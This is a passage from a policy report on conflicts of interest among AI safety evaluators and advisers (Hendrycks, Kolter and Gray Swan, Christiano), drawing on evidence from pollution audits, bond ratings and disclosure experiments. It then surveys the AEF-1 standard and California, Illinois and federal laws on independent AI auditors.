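Hendrycks avoided this problem at xAI by taking no shares and a salary of $1 a year. Before Musk launched the company, the Center's newsletter, which Hendrycks edits, had warned that a new Musk venture would probably intensify competition between developers and leave less time for safety. Hendrycks then emailed a senior xAI employee to ask how the company would approach safety, and that exchange led to the job. He told TIME in 2023 that the warning still stood. Owning xAI shares would have given him a financial reason to drop it, because policies that slowed the race between developers could have reduced the value of the shares.

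Even with a salary of $1, Hendrycks had a reason to be gentle with xAI. He expected it to become a leading developer and wanted to help make its systems as safe as possible. He would have lost that chance if the company had dismissed him, much as an evaluator loses access to models after offending a developer. This pressure does not depend on money, though it is weaker for someone who has another job and does not need the income.

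Hendrycks had similar terms at Scale AI, which paid him $12 a year and gave him no equity. Scale AI labels the data that other companies use to train their models, and Hendrycks said he had worked with the company over the previous year on research and model evaluation. His terms limited what he could earn, but Scale AI could still benefit from his reputation and contacts. Goldman pointed out that the company gained an adviser with contacts throughout the AI industry, including Musk, who was then close to the incoming Trump administration.

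In April 2025 a Singapore government website still listed him as xAI's safety adviser, with the same symbolic salary and no equity. His terms at Scale AI date from November 2024, and either arrangement may have changed since.

### Kolter and OpenAI's safety committee

Two weeks after Gray Swan announced that Hendrycks would divest, OpenAI (2024) announced that Kolter was joining its board and its Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI disclosed that he was Chief Technical Advisor at Gray Swan, which it described as a start-up specialising in AI safety and security, but did not mention that he had co-founded the company. A later conference biography, Datadog's *Zico Kolter*, listed him as both co-founder and Chief Technical Advisor, alongside his role at OpenAI.

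Kolter believed in the kind of outside testing that Gray Swan sells. "You can't rely on companies to do all their own auditing," he said in The Bradford Era's *CMU director Zico Kolter joins OpenAI board focused on safety* (2024).

When Kolter joined the committee, it already included Sam Altman, who had a conflict of interest because, as chief executive, he wanted to release the models the committee was supposed to judge. Altman left the committee in September 2024 and Kolter became its chair. According to Fortune (2024), the change seemed to be a response to concerns about conflicts of interest. Altman remained chief executive, so he still had an interest in releasing the models. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, he also kept his seat on the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, and the committee is part of that board.

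Kolter's position became more prominent in October 2025, when OpenAI converted its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The Foundation still controls the company. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which set out the state's conditions for not objecting, named Kolter as chair of the safety committee. The chair must sit on the Foundation's board but not on the company's, although he may attend all the company's board meetings. The committee kept its power to stop OpenAI from releasing a model, even one within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. In decisions about safety and security, directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the financial interests of its shareholders "or any other interest".

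Read literally, that last rule also forbids Kolter to consider Gray Swan's interests, but a director can obey it only if he notices when another interest is influencing him. By May 2026 Gray Swan was advertising that OpenAI used its platform. Link wrote that developers had built Gray Swan's benchmarks into their pre-release safety evaluations, and Wing Venture Capital wrote that the company's tools had helped to "harden GPT-5 and Claude". Kolter could therefore end up deciding whether a model was safe partly on evidence from his own company.

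Kolter might be lenient with OpenAI because it could take its business away from Gray Swan, or he might ask for more red-teaming, which would be good for Gray Swan. OpenAI's staff also know that a founder of one of their suppliers chairs the committee that can stop their launches, and they might prefer that supplier even if he never mentioned it. Gray Swan does not say how many shares Kolter owns, but a co-founder who is also chief scientist would normally own some.

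There is some evidence that Kolter has not been lenient, and none of this shows that he has. During Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman in May 2026, Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, that its requests for more information had delayed others, and that nobody at OpenAI had resisted. His testimony appears in Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026), a report by critics of OpenAI's restructuring. Someone trying to win a customer's favour would be unlikely to delay its product. But Kolter did not explain when or why the committee asked for the delays, or say whether Gray Swan's tests played a part.

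Wing Venture Capital treats Kolter's two roles as a selling point. It calls him "a Chief Scientist embedded at the center of frontier AI governance" and argues that rivals could not assemble a similar founding team by hiring. The more valuable his OpenAI role is to Gray Swan, the more reason OpenAI has to explain how it manages the connection. Gray Swan did not mention in its funding announcement that its chief scientist oversees safety at OpenAI.

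OpenAI may have a private rule that keeps Kolter out of decisions involving Gray Swan. The memorandum requires OpenAI to maintain "robust" conflict of interest policies, but contains no recusal rule for him. It also requires most of the company's directors to be independent, with no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgement. This standard does not apply to Kolter because he does not sit on the company's board, but OpenAI describes him as an independent director of the Foundation. Neither OpenAI's announcement of his appointment nor Gray Swan's funding announcement mentioned recusal. Not For Private Gain reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had not disclosed the details of its conflict of interest policy, so outsiders cannot check whether it covers him.

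The same report raised questions about other directors. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both of OpenAI's boards in July 2026, run companies that OpenAI profiles on its website as customers. The company's board decides which of its own directors count as independent. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to publish the standard it uses and the names of the directors who meet it.

Nathan Calvin, one of the report's authors, had worked for the Center's lobbying arm during the campaign for SB 1047 and had since become general counsel at Encode, another of the bill's sponsors. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, had earlier quoted Calvin as saying that Kolter had the right background for the job, though Calvin also wanted the committee to hire its own staff. Such staff could also help with the conflict by reviewing Gray Swan's results without relying on its co-founder.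 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

### Christiano's recusal

OpenAI has published a recusal rule for Paul Christiano, another member of the safety committee led by Kolter. Christiano led research at OpenAI on aligning AI systems with human interests from 2017 to 2021, and later joined the US government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and the safety committee in September 2026.

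Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that Christiano was joining both boards and described his government work in the past tense. But according to the OpenAI Foundation's own announcement, he has a vote only on the Foundation's board, is a non-voting observer on the company's, and is still a senior adviser at CAISI. The day after his appointment, Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* also described him as a government adviser. He was therefore going to help oversee OpenAI while working for an agency that evaluates frontier models.

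The Foundation stated in a footnote that Christiano will recuse himself in his government job from "all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations". Recusing himself from all evaluations, not just those of OpenAI's models, keeps him from judging competitors such as Anthropic and Google, and possibly learning about their unreleased models, while he sits on OpenAI's safety committee.

Christiano remains an adviser to CAISI, but the agency can no longer use him to evaluate frontier models, which was part of his work there and at its predecessor.

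The footnote limits what Christiano does for the government but not what he does at OpenAI, where the committee might discuss the company's dealings with CAISI. Recusal also doesn't address any confidential information he has already learned about other developers' models. It is unclear whether a safety standard that applied to every developer would count as an OpenAI-related matter. CAISI would be better placed than the Foundation to answer that and to explain who checks that he follows the rule.

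The announcement does not mention whether Christiano owned OpenAI shares. Readers of the forum LessWrong asked him under his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*. He replied that he had no OpenAI equity when he joined the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the agency that houses CAISI, and still had none. He also confirmed, for the first time in public, that he had signed OpenAI's standard agreement for departing employees. Readers understood the agreement to restrict criticism of the company, although Christiano disputed one analysis of its legal and practical effects. A promise not to criticise a former employer can create a conflict of interest even for someone who owns no shares.

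Other readers worried about loyalty. One, who had also been affiliated with OpenAI, took Christiano's decision to join as a commitment not to speak honestly about what AI companies were doing. Another thought it reasonable for some experts to join powerful institutions and give up their public voice, as long as others stayed independent.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at about 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years. But he added that his decision to join neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's safety practices. An outside expert could have criticised those practices by name, but a new director has obvious reasons to raise his objections in private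 first.

### Choosing a remedy

The table compares the five arrangements.

| Person and role | Conflicting interest | Who raised it | What the public learned | Remedy | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks, campaigner for SB 1047 | Shares in Gray Swan | Critics on X and Gorrell | That he had a stake, but not its size | Divestment | Unpaid advisory post, reputation |
| Hendrycks, head of the Center for AI Safety | Posts at xAI and Scale AI | Hendrycks, who disclosed his terms | Pay of $1 and $12 a year, no equity | Declining shares from the start | Access he could lose |
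| Altman, member of OpenAI's safety committee | His job as OpenAI's chief executive | Unnamed critics, according to press reports | Both roles | Leaving the committee | His job and his seat on the Foundation's board |
| Kolter, chair of OpenAI's safety committee | Co-founder and chief scientist of Gray Swan | OpenAI disclosed his advisory post; critics asked about directors' conflicts in general | Both roles, but not the size of any holding | None published | His post at Gray Swan |
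| Christiano, adviser at CAISI | Seat on the OpenAI Foundation's board | The Foundation; readers asked about shares | Both roles, no OpenAI equity | Recusal from some government work | Knowledge of rivals, loyalty |

In July 2024, Hendrycks dealt with a conflict over one bill by selling his shares, which let him keep campaigning for it. Recusal would not have worked because he was one of the bill's leading advocates, and staying out of decisions about it would have meant leaving the campaign. The sale also helped the bill's other supporters, who kept a witness who knew the subject, while Hendrycks bore the financial cost himself.

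Leaving a role works well when somebody else can easily do the job. OpenAI's safety committee did not need Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, as a member, and it was more credible without him. Altman remained in charge of the staff who prepare models for release and could presumably still influence what the committee heard, but he no longer had a vote on whether his own company's models were safe.

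Recusal suits a person whose conflict affects only some decisions, which colleagues can make instead. Christiano's rule removes a large part of his government work, but he can still advise on other subjects. Recusal also costs him no money, which makes it easier to accept than divestment. But it depends on someone noticing when a conflict arises. Christiano and CAISI will have to apply the rule to each new piece of work, whereas a sale of shares happens once.

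A rule as broad as Christiano's would hardly work for Kolter. He chairs a committee that decides whether models are safe to release, and he could do little in that role if he stayed out of all matters involving Gray Swan and all model evaluations. Even a narrower rule, under which he left the room whenever the committee discussed Gray Swan's results, might exclude him from decisions about some of the most important launches. Recusal becomes less practical as OpenAI relies more on Gray Swan.

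Kolter could instead sell any shares he owns and give up his post at Gray Swan, but the company would lose its chief scientist and he would still have a founder's attachment to it. He could also resign as chair, which would lose OpenAI an expert in that role, or OpenAI could buy its red-teaming elsewhere and lose a supplier it knows. If OpenAI considers these drawbacks too serious, it could at least publish the rule that Kolter follows when Gray Swan's work comes before his committee, as the Foundation did for Christiano in one sentence.

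## What research shows about paid judgement

Divestment, recusal and resignation are worthwhile only if private interests change what experts report. Nobody can measure this for Hendrycks or Kolter, because nobody can observe what either would report without those interests. Economists and psychologists have measured it in other fields, where many people make similar judgements that can later be checked against the facts.

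### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from a field experiment in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how factories got their environmental audits.

Since 1996, a court order had required heavily polluting plants to hire an auditor, who measured their air and water pollution three times a year and reported to the plant and the regulator. This is a client-pays model, in which the company being evaluated chooses and pays its evaluator. An auditing firm could serve a plant for no more than three years in a row and could lose its licence over an inaccurate report. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper one at a typical textile plant would cost about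 40,000, so many auditors were apparently skipping some measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers left 240 of them under the old system. For the other 233, which they chose at random, they made four changes:

- A random draw decided which auditor each plant got.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
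- Staff from independent engineering colleges re-measured a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, without notice and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some plants in the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors in the old system reported that 93 per cent of plants met the legal limit, but the independent readings showed that 59 per cent exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the independent readings. Auditors who made up a number seem to have chosen one that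 was legal but not suspiciously low. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

The four changes cut these false reports by about 80 per cent. Auditing firms that worked in both groups at once also reported more violations at the plants in the new system, so better auditors cannot explain the improvement. But some false reporting continued. For smoke particles, 39 per cent of auditors' readings in the new system fell just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of independent readings.

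Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants in the old system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. A few plants in the old system had extremely high readings, and capping those readings shrinks the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Plants had good reason to respond to honest reports, since the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment.

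The experiment cannot separate the effects of the four changes, because the plants in the new system got all of them together. The researchers would have needed one group of plants with random assignment only, another with re-inspection only, and so on, and they had too few plants for that. They also expected the changes to depend on each other. A reputation for leniency still brings in work if plants can choose their auditors, even when someone re-checks a fifth of the readings. An auditor whose readings nobody re-checks can take the higher fee and accept a bribe as well.

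In the new system, the pollution that auditors reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy payments began. Auditors in the old system also became more accurate after a surprise re-check of one of their plants. Checking and rewarding accuracy therefore probably helped in their own right, though this evidence does not come from a randomised comparison. It also doesn't show how much it mattered who chose and paid the auditor, which is the main question about AI evaluators.

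### Bond ratings and Arthur Andersen

Better evidence on the effect of payment alone comes from the bond market. A company pays less interest on its bonds if a rating agency judges it likely to repay. In the early 1970s Moody's charged the companies that issued bonds, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged the investors who used its ratings. In July 1974 S&P began charging issuers too.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds. Moody's gave higher ratings than S&P until S&P switched from charging investors to charging bond issuers. S&P's ratings then rose until the two no longer differed. Moody's did not change its fee model during this time, and a general improvement in the bonds should have raised its ratings too.

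An earlier summary, *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2011), covers bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P's ratings rose on average by about a fifth of a rating category. That lowered the issuer's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which saved about $51,000 a year.

S&P raised its ratings modestly, and only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or that came from weaker borrowers, who had more to gain from a better grade. This is the pattern one would expect from a conflict of interest.

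Higher ratings can still be accurate. According to *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014), agencies that charged issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults, relative to agencies that charged investors. One possible reason is that companies share more information with an agency they have hired.

Charging investors instead of bond issuers may only change the direction of a rating agency's bias. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Investors who want those yields benefit from a generous rating, because regulations make them hold more capital against bonds with low ratings. AI evaluators funded by donations may be similarly biased toward what their donors want.

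The rating agencies' best-known failure came before the financial crisis of 2008. Banks bundled loans into securities and paid agencies to rate them, and many received AAA, the safest grade. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, argues that a bank could go to a more compliant agency if an analyst objected. He adds that the penalties came years later and never threatened the agencies' survival, while an agency that refused the work would have lost customers at once. Some of the errors seem to have had causes other than ignorance. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Griffin and Tang, which found that one agency's internal monitoring team judged such securities more accurately than the team closer to the business.

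The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron, which went bankrupt in 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its profits by hundreds of millions of dollars. According to Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Andersen had also earned millions from consulting for Enron and ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. One scandal cannot show how often consulting fees corrupt an audit, because nobody hears about the clients who bought both services and got an honest report. But it is a good reason to ask what else an evaluator sells to a developer, as critics did when Anthropic hired Accenture.

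Less than a month before Enron went bankrupt, 11 of the 16 stock analysts who followed the company still recommended buying its shares. Investment banks had earned $323 million in fees from Enron over the years. Yet Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, think that many of those who recommended Enron plausibly believed their own advice. In their view, most bias from conflicts of interest is unintentional and arises when a sincere expert faces an uncertain question and settles on the answer that suits him.

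### Whether disclosure helps

The most common remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it and let the audience take it into account. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah noted in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure. Disclosure takes little effort and lets the expert keep both the job and the money.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosing a conflict of interest can make matters worse. Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the full results. In the experiment, 147 students played a game with six jars of coins, worth $18.16 on average. Some were advisers, who could examine each jar closely and knew it held between $10 and $30. The others were estimators, who saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion and guessed the jar's value. Estimators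 always earned more for accurate guesses.

In one version of the game, advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two, they earned more when the estimator guessed too high. The researchers hid this conflict from estimators in one of those two versions and disclosed it in the other, in large bold type just under the advice. Advisers also recorded their private estimates of each jar's value.

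| Average result | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Advisers with an undisclosed conflict of interest inflated their suggestions, and advisers whose conflict was disclosed inflated theirs by about twice as much. Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4. Estimators trusted the advice less after disclosure, but the gap between the suggestions and their guesses grew by less than $2.50. They therefore corrected for only part of the extra bias and made larger errors.

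The increases in the advisers' bias and the estimators' errors were statistically significant, but the extra discounting was not, and the fall in estimators' earnings was borderline. The students tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes brought a guess closer to the truth by accident, which is why a hidden conflict appears harmless in the table. When Cain measured errors against what advisers without a conflict thought the jars were worth, the average error was $3.41 with no conflict, $4.52 with a hidden one and $6.20 with a disclosed one.

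Cain ran a follow-up in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses near the university. Each estimator had detailed facts about every house and kept the same adviser throughout. The houses had sold for about $190,000. Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested $236,137 on average, and those who had to disclose the conflict in their own handwriting suggested $255,394. Disclosure affected earnings much as it had in the coin experiment.

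The researchers suggest two reasons for the advisers' behaviour. Advisers may exaggerate a claim because they expect the audience to discount it, and they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports later experiments that examined both reasons.

People have trouble ignoring a number they have heard. Cain and a colleague gave 112 students a figure for the US population that was 50 per cent too high or too low, along with similar figures for other questions. They told some students that the figures came from someone who wanted them to answer too high or too low. The figures still influenced the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

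Cain and Banker describe experiments by other researchers in which disclosure reduced bias because advisers had reputations to protect, listeners could punish bad advice, or advisers worked under a medical norm of putting patients first. They object that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to spot. In some of them, advisers knew the true value almost exactly, so a suggestion outside a narrow range had to be a lie. Cain helped run the original study and his reputation is tied to it, but the objection seems right, because a patient can rarely tell whether a drug failed because the doctor was biased or because the illness was hard to treat.

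In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a version of the coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to consider. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can still worsen the problem and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

Disclosure thus seems to work best when listeners can find out later who was right and act on it. If Hendrycks had told the Assembly committee about his Gray Swan shares, its members might still have discounted his testimony too little. But they had help that the students lacked, since opponents of the bill testified at the same hearing and the committee had its own staff. SecureBio's readers are closer to the position of the estimators, because they cannot check a result or work out from a promise to disclose funding how far to adjust it.

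### How far the findings carry over

None of these studies examines advocates who own part of a company that would sell a service they want the law to require. The Gujarat auditors and S&P took fees from the companies they judged, so the findings about them are more relevant to evaluators that depend on AI developers. Those findings support the view that such dependence makes reports more lenient. But the bias was very large in Gujarat and modest at S&P, so there is no standard figure to apply to an AI evaluator.

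Hendrycks stood to gain financially from alarm about AI. The coin experiment is the closest match to his position, because its advisers also gained when other people guessed too high. But those advisers were students who could earn up to $5.50 within the hour by misleading one stranger. Hendrycks's possible gain was distant and uncertain, which may have made it less tempting, though it could have been far larger. The students also had no prior beliefs about the jars of coins, whereas Hendrycks had been warning about AI for years, so his shares may have changed his advice less than the students' pay changed theirs.

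The closest evidence on ownership again concerns Moody's. Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors together owned about 23.5 per cent of the agency from 2001 to 2010. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, found that Moody's rated bonds more favourably than S&P did when those two shareholders had important investments in the issuer. The difference grew with the size and length of the investment. Both agencies charged issuers by then, so fees alone are unlikely to explain it. The parallel in AI would be an investor with large holdings in both a developer and its evaluator, and Hendrycks was not in that position.

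The Gujarat remedy is harder to copy in AI testing, partly because of secrecy. In Gujarat, a second team could go to the same chimney ten days after the auditor, take the same measurement and compare it with a legal limit. A team re-checking a test for biological misuse would need the same version of the model, which only the developer can provide, and permission to see questions that the first team keeps confidential. The two teams might also disagree about how much help from a model is dangerous.

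AI evaluators also have few possible clients. An auditing firm in Gujarat that lost one plant could look for work at hundreds of others, while an evaluator that offends one frontier developer may lose a large part of its work. The bond studies suggest that this increases the pressure, since S&P raised its ratings where it expected higher fees. Random assignment would also be less effective if only three organisations were qualified to run a test, because each developer would soon get the same evaluator again. Scholl adds that random assignment would remove the competition that is supposed to make evaluators better.

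Bias is hard to detect from only a few cases. Duflo and colleagues had more than 13,000 pollution readings from auditors' reports. Suppose instead that an evaluator tests ten AI models and reports serious problems in only one, when an honest evaluator would find them in 30 per cent of models on average. An honest evaluator would still report problems in one model or none about 15 per cent of the time by chance, so the low count alone wouldn't show that this evaluator was lenient.

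Rare catastrophes make it even harder to learn who was right. Some bonds default every year, so researchers can eventually compare ratings with results. But if an evaluator wrongly approves ten models, each with a 1 per cent chance of enabling a biological attack, there is about a 90 per cent chance that no attack follows and the evaluator's record looks perfect. An advocate who exaggerates the danger is equally hard to catch, because he can say that his warnings prevented an attack. Fines are a weak deterrent when mistakes are rarely discovered, and the fines may be small even when a mistake is discovered. Scholl notes that the accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of just $745,000.

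The Gujarat remedies may also work less well on sincere people. An auditor who invents a reading knows that a second measurement could expose him, but an evaluator who honestly interprets an unclear result in a developer's favour does not fear checks, because he does not think he is doing anything wrong. If Cain and Banker are right that most bias is unintentional, removing the financial interest, through a pooled fund for evaluators or a sale of shares, should help more than threatening people with checks. The Gujarat experiment might have tested this if it had been large enough to try each change separately.

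## Rules on who may evaluate and who pays

By late 2026, evaluators and legislators had written several sets of rules on conflicts of interest in AI testing. Most apply to evaluators that take money from the developers they test. Critics accused Hendrycks of a different conflict, owning part of an evaluator while campaigning for a law that would bring it customers. The rules hardly affect advocates in that position, because they mostly govern how evaluators judge AI systems rather than what advocates tell legislators.

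### AEF-1

The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of independent evaluation organisations. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, hosted the network's public launch in San Diego and promised a new standard for independent evaluations there, according to its event page, *AI Evaluator Forum*. That standard was presumably AEF-1. It is voluntary, so developers can legally refuse its terms, and evaluators that ignore it risk only their reputations.

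SecureBio helped write AEF-1 and has adopted it. Its published principles show how it applies the standard, including how it limits fees and developers' edits. It also asks for a version of the model close to the public release and another without safety filters or safety training. If it gets too little access to judge a risk, it must say so in its public report. SecureBio chooses its own methods and reports which tests it ran, their settings and results, and how long it had the model.

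SecureBio has added rules of its own. Where it can make results public, it publishes a report or statement alongside the developer's, so that nobody reads its findings out of context. It also keeps some test questions entirely private. If a model does much better on the questions SecureBio has shared than on the private ones, the developer may have trained it on the shared questions, which SecureBio forbids.

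The principles are much less specific about equity. SecureBio promises to disclose "other potential conflicts of interest relevant to the assessment" and refers readers to a separate policy. A tester's shares in the developer under test would clearly be relevant. Koivula and Tlaie think such holdings are likely, because some testers will come from AI companies and usually cannot sell their shares right away. A campaigner's shares in the evaluator itself would be less clearly relevant, because they have no particular connection with the model under test.

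AEF-1 binds only the evaluators that adopt it, but a contract also binds the developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on evaluators who work inside AI companies, recommends that this contract protect the evaluator's independence and set terms on access, security and legal risk. It warns that an assessment could be less credible if the developer has too much control over the evaluator's notes and records. It also suggests rotating evaluators, because people who assess the same company repeatedly may grow too comfortable with it. None of these terms would apply to an evaluator's owners when they lobby for a law.

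### California's laws

Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits from 2026. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. An earlier version would also have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

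A year later Newsom signed two laws about the auditors themselves. SB 813 creates an official designation for independent verification organisations (IVOs). By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must decide what an auditor has to show to become an IVO and how it can lose that status. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), directs the agency to consider whether an IVO manages its conflicts of interest, including by "ensuring financial relationships do not impact the judgment and decisionmaking of the IVO".

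Under the law, an IVO "may accept payment from a party being assessed at reasonable market rates", but it "shall not accept terms which condition any payment" on the results. It must also have "no operational or management dependence on the party being assessed or its affiliates", and each year it must report any funding changes that bear on its independence. These rules do not stop a developer from hiring a more lenient IVO the following year.

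The companion law, AB 1405, sets up a public register. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) also contains the more detailed rules on independence. An auditor may not audit a company if any "financial, business, employment, or other interest or relationship" could reasonably be expected to compromise the auditor's independence or objectivity. Reasonable pay for the audit does not by itself count as a prohibited interest.

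AB 1405 also forbids auditors to evaluate their own work. If Gray Swan had designed a developer's safeguards, it could not have audited them. SecureBio gave developers lists of dangerous biological topics for filtering training data. If those lists counted as a material part of a filter's design, SecureBio could not audit that filter.

The law is weaker on auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit. Earlier versions would have barred auditors from working for a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final version only bars the individuals working on an audit from seeking or accepting a job with the company during that work. An auditor could therefore write a favourable report and apply for a job with the developer as soon as the audit ends. The law still bars people from an audit if they worked on its subject matter for the company in the previous 12 months.

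Licensed accountants satisfy AB 1405's independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them. This spares the large accounting firms a second set of rules and may give them an advantage over small specialists.

Both laws define a covered audit as a check of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An audit of whether a developer was following its SB 53 framework would probably qualify. A SecureBio test of a new model's virology knowledge, run for the developer, probably would not, because no California law requires it. A mid-2026 draft of SB 813 also covered assessments made under an "advanced safety standard", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813*. The final definition leaves most pre-release testing of frontier models outside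 AB 1405's independence rules.

The rules do even less about advocates who own part of an auditor. AB 1405's main clause covers auditors' independence from the companies they audit, and an advocate's shares in an auditor do not tie it to those companies. Auditors must register their business name, services, certifications and methods, but not their owners. If Hendrycks had owned part of a registered auditor, a legislator might not have learned of his stake from the firm's registration.

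SB 813 allows more discretion. Its conflict-of-interest clause covers anything that could undermine an IVO's integrity or quality, so the agency could require applicants to name their owners and disclose any campaigning those owners do, though it isn't obliged to. BSA, a software industry group, complained in a letter that the bill set few objective minimum qualifications for IVOs. It also argued that policymakers should decide where independent verification is necessary before regulating the organisations that provide it.

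### Where audits are compulsory

Neither of California's new laws requires anyone to buy an audit, and SB 813 states explicitly that no developer has to hire an IVO. Illinois, however, requires frontier developers to undergo outside audits.

Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. Qualified professionals must audit the developers' assessments of catastrophic risk, according to a survey of American legislation in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). The law forces developers to buy audits, which is roughly what critics said SB 1047 would do. If an advocate had campaigned for SB 315 while owning part of an auditing firm, his income would have been more closely linked to the law than Hendrycks's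 was to SB 1047.

Other states have moved more cautiously. Kalkar and colleagues report that Connecticut launched a pilot in May 2026 that lets the state select up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs). Virginia asked its Technology and Science Commission to study the idea. An Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence for organisations that can show they are independent of the AI industry. An evaluator that depends on developers would fail that test, but the test might not address the complaint from Gray Swan's critics, which was about a founder's closeness to a campaign for regulation.

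The federal FRONTIER Act would go further than Illinois by requiring large frontier developers to undergo an assessment every six months by IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce. Members of both parties introduced it in July 2026. A June discussion draft had proposed that CAISI do most of the licensing. In September, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who co-chairs the House AI caucus, called for a committee vote, Jefferson Public Radio reported. Kalkar and colleagues still listed the bill as a proposal in November.

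California may add more requirements. Newsom asked a group of experts to report in November 2026 on whether the most powerful AI developers should have to accept evaluators inside their companies. He also asked them whether the state should set standards for an adequate AI audit.

Requiring audits would increase demand for them without necessarily improving them. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy a law. Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, worries more about voluntary tests that companies run for show, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent them. Both could be right. A law can force a company to admit an auditor, but the auditor will learn less if staff treat the audit as paperwork.

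### Who shaped the rules

The nonprofit Fathom has done more than most to promote IVOs. It helped draft the FRONTIER Act, and the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists it as the source, or sponsor, of SB 813. The Center's lobbying arm had much the same role in SB 1047.

The March 2025 version of SB 813 gave developers immunity from civil claims over harm caused by a model if a state-approved private body had certified the model, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). A later version replaced immunity with a presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut in court. That presumption was also gone by the time the bill became a plan for a state commission on AI safety, according to the summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Under the law as enacted, an audit is "relevant to, but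 not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

These changes made certification much less valuable to developers. A company facing a billion-dollar lawsuit would pay an IVO several million dollars for immunity, but far less for a document that a court might not find persuasive. The early version would therefore have created a large market for IVOs without requiring anyone to buy their services.

Fathom has no shareholders who could profit from such a market, but its leaders or donors could benefit if they have financial interests in organisations that might become IVOs. Neither California law requires a bill's sponsors to disclose such interests.

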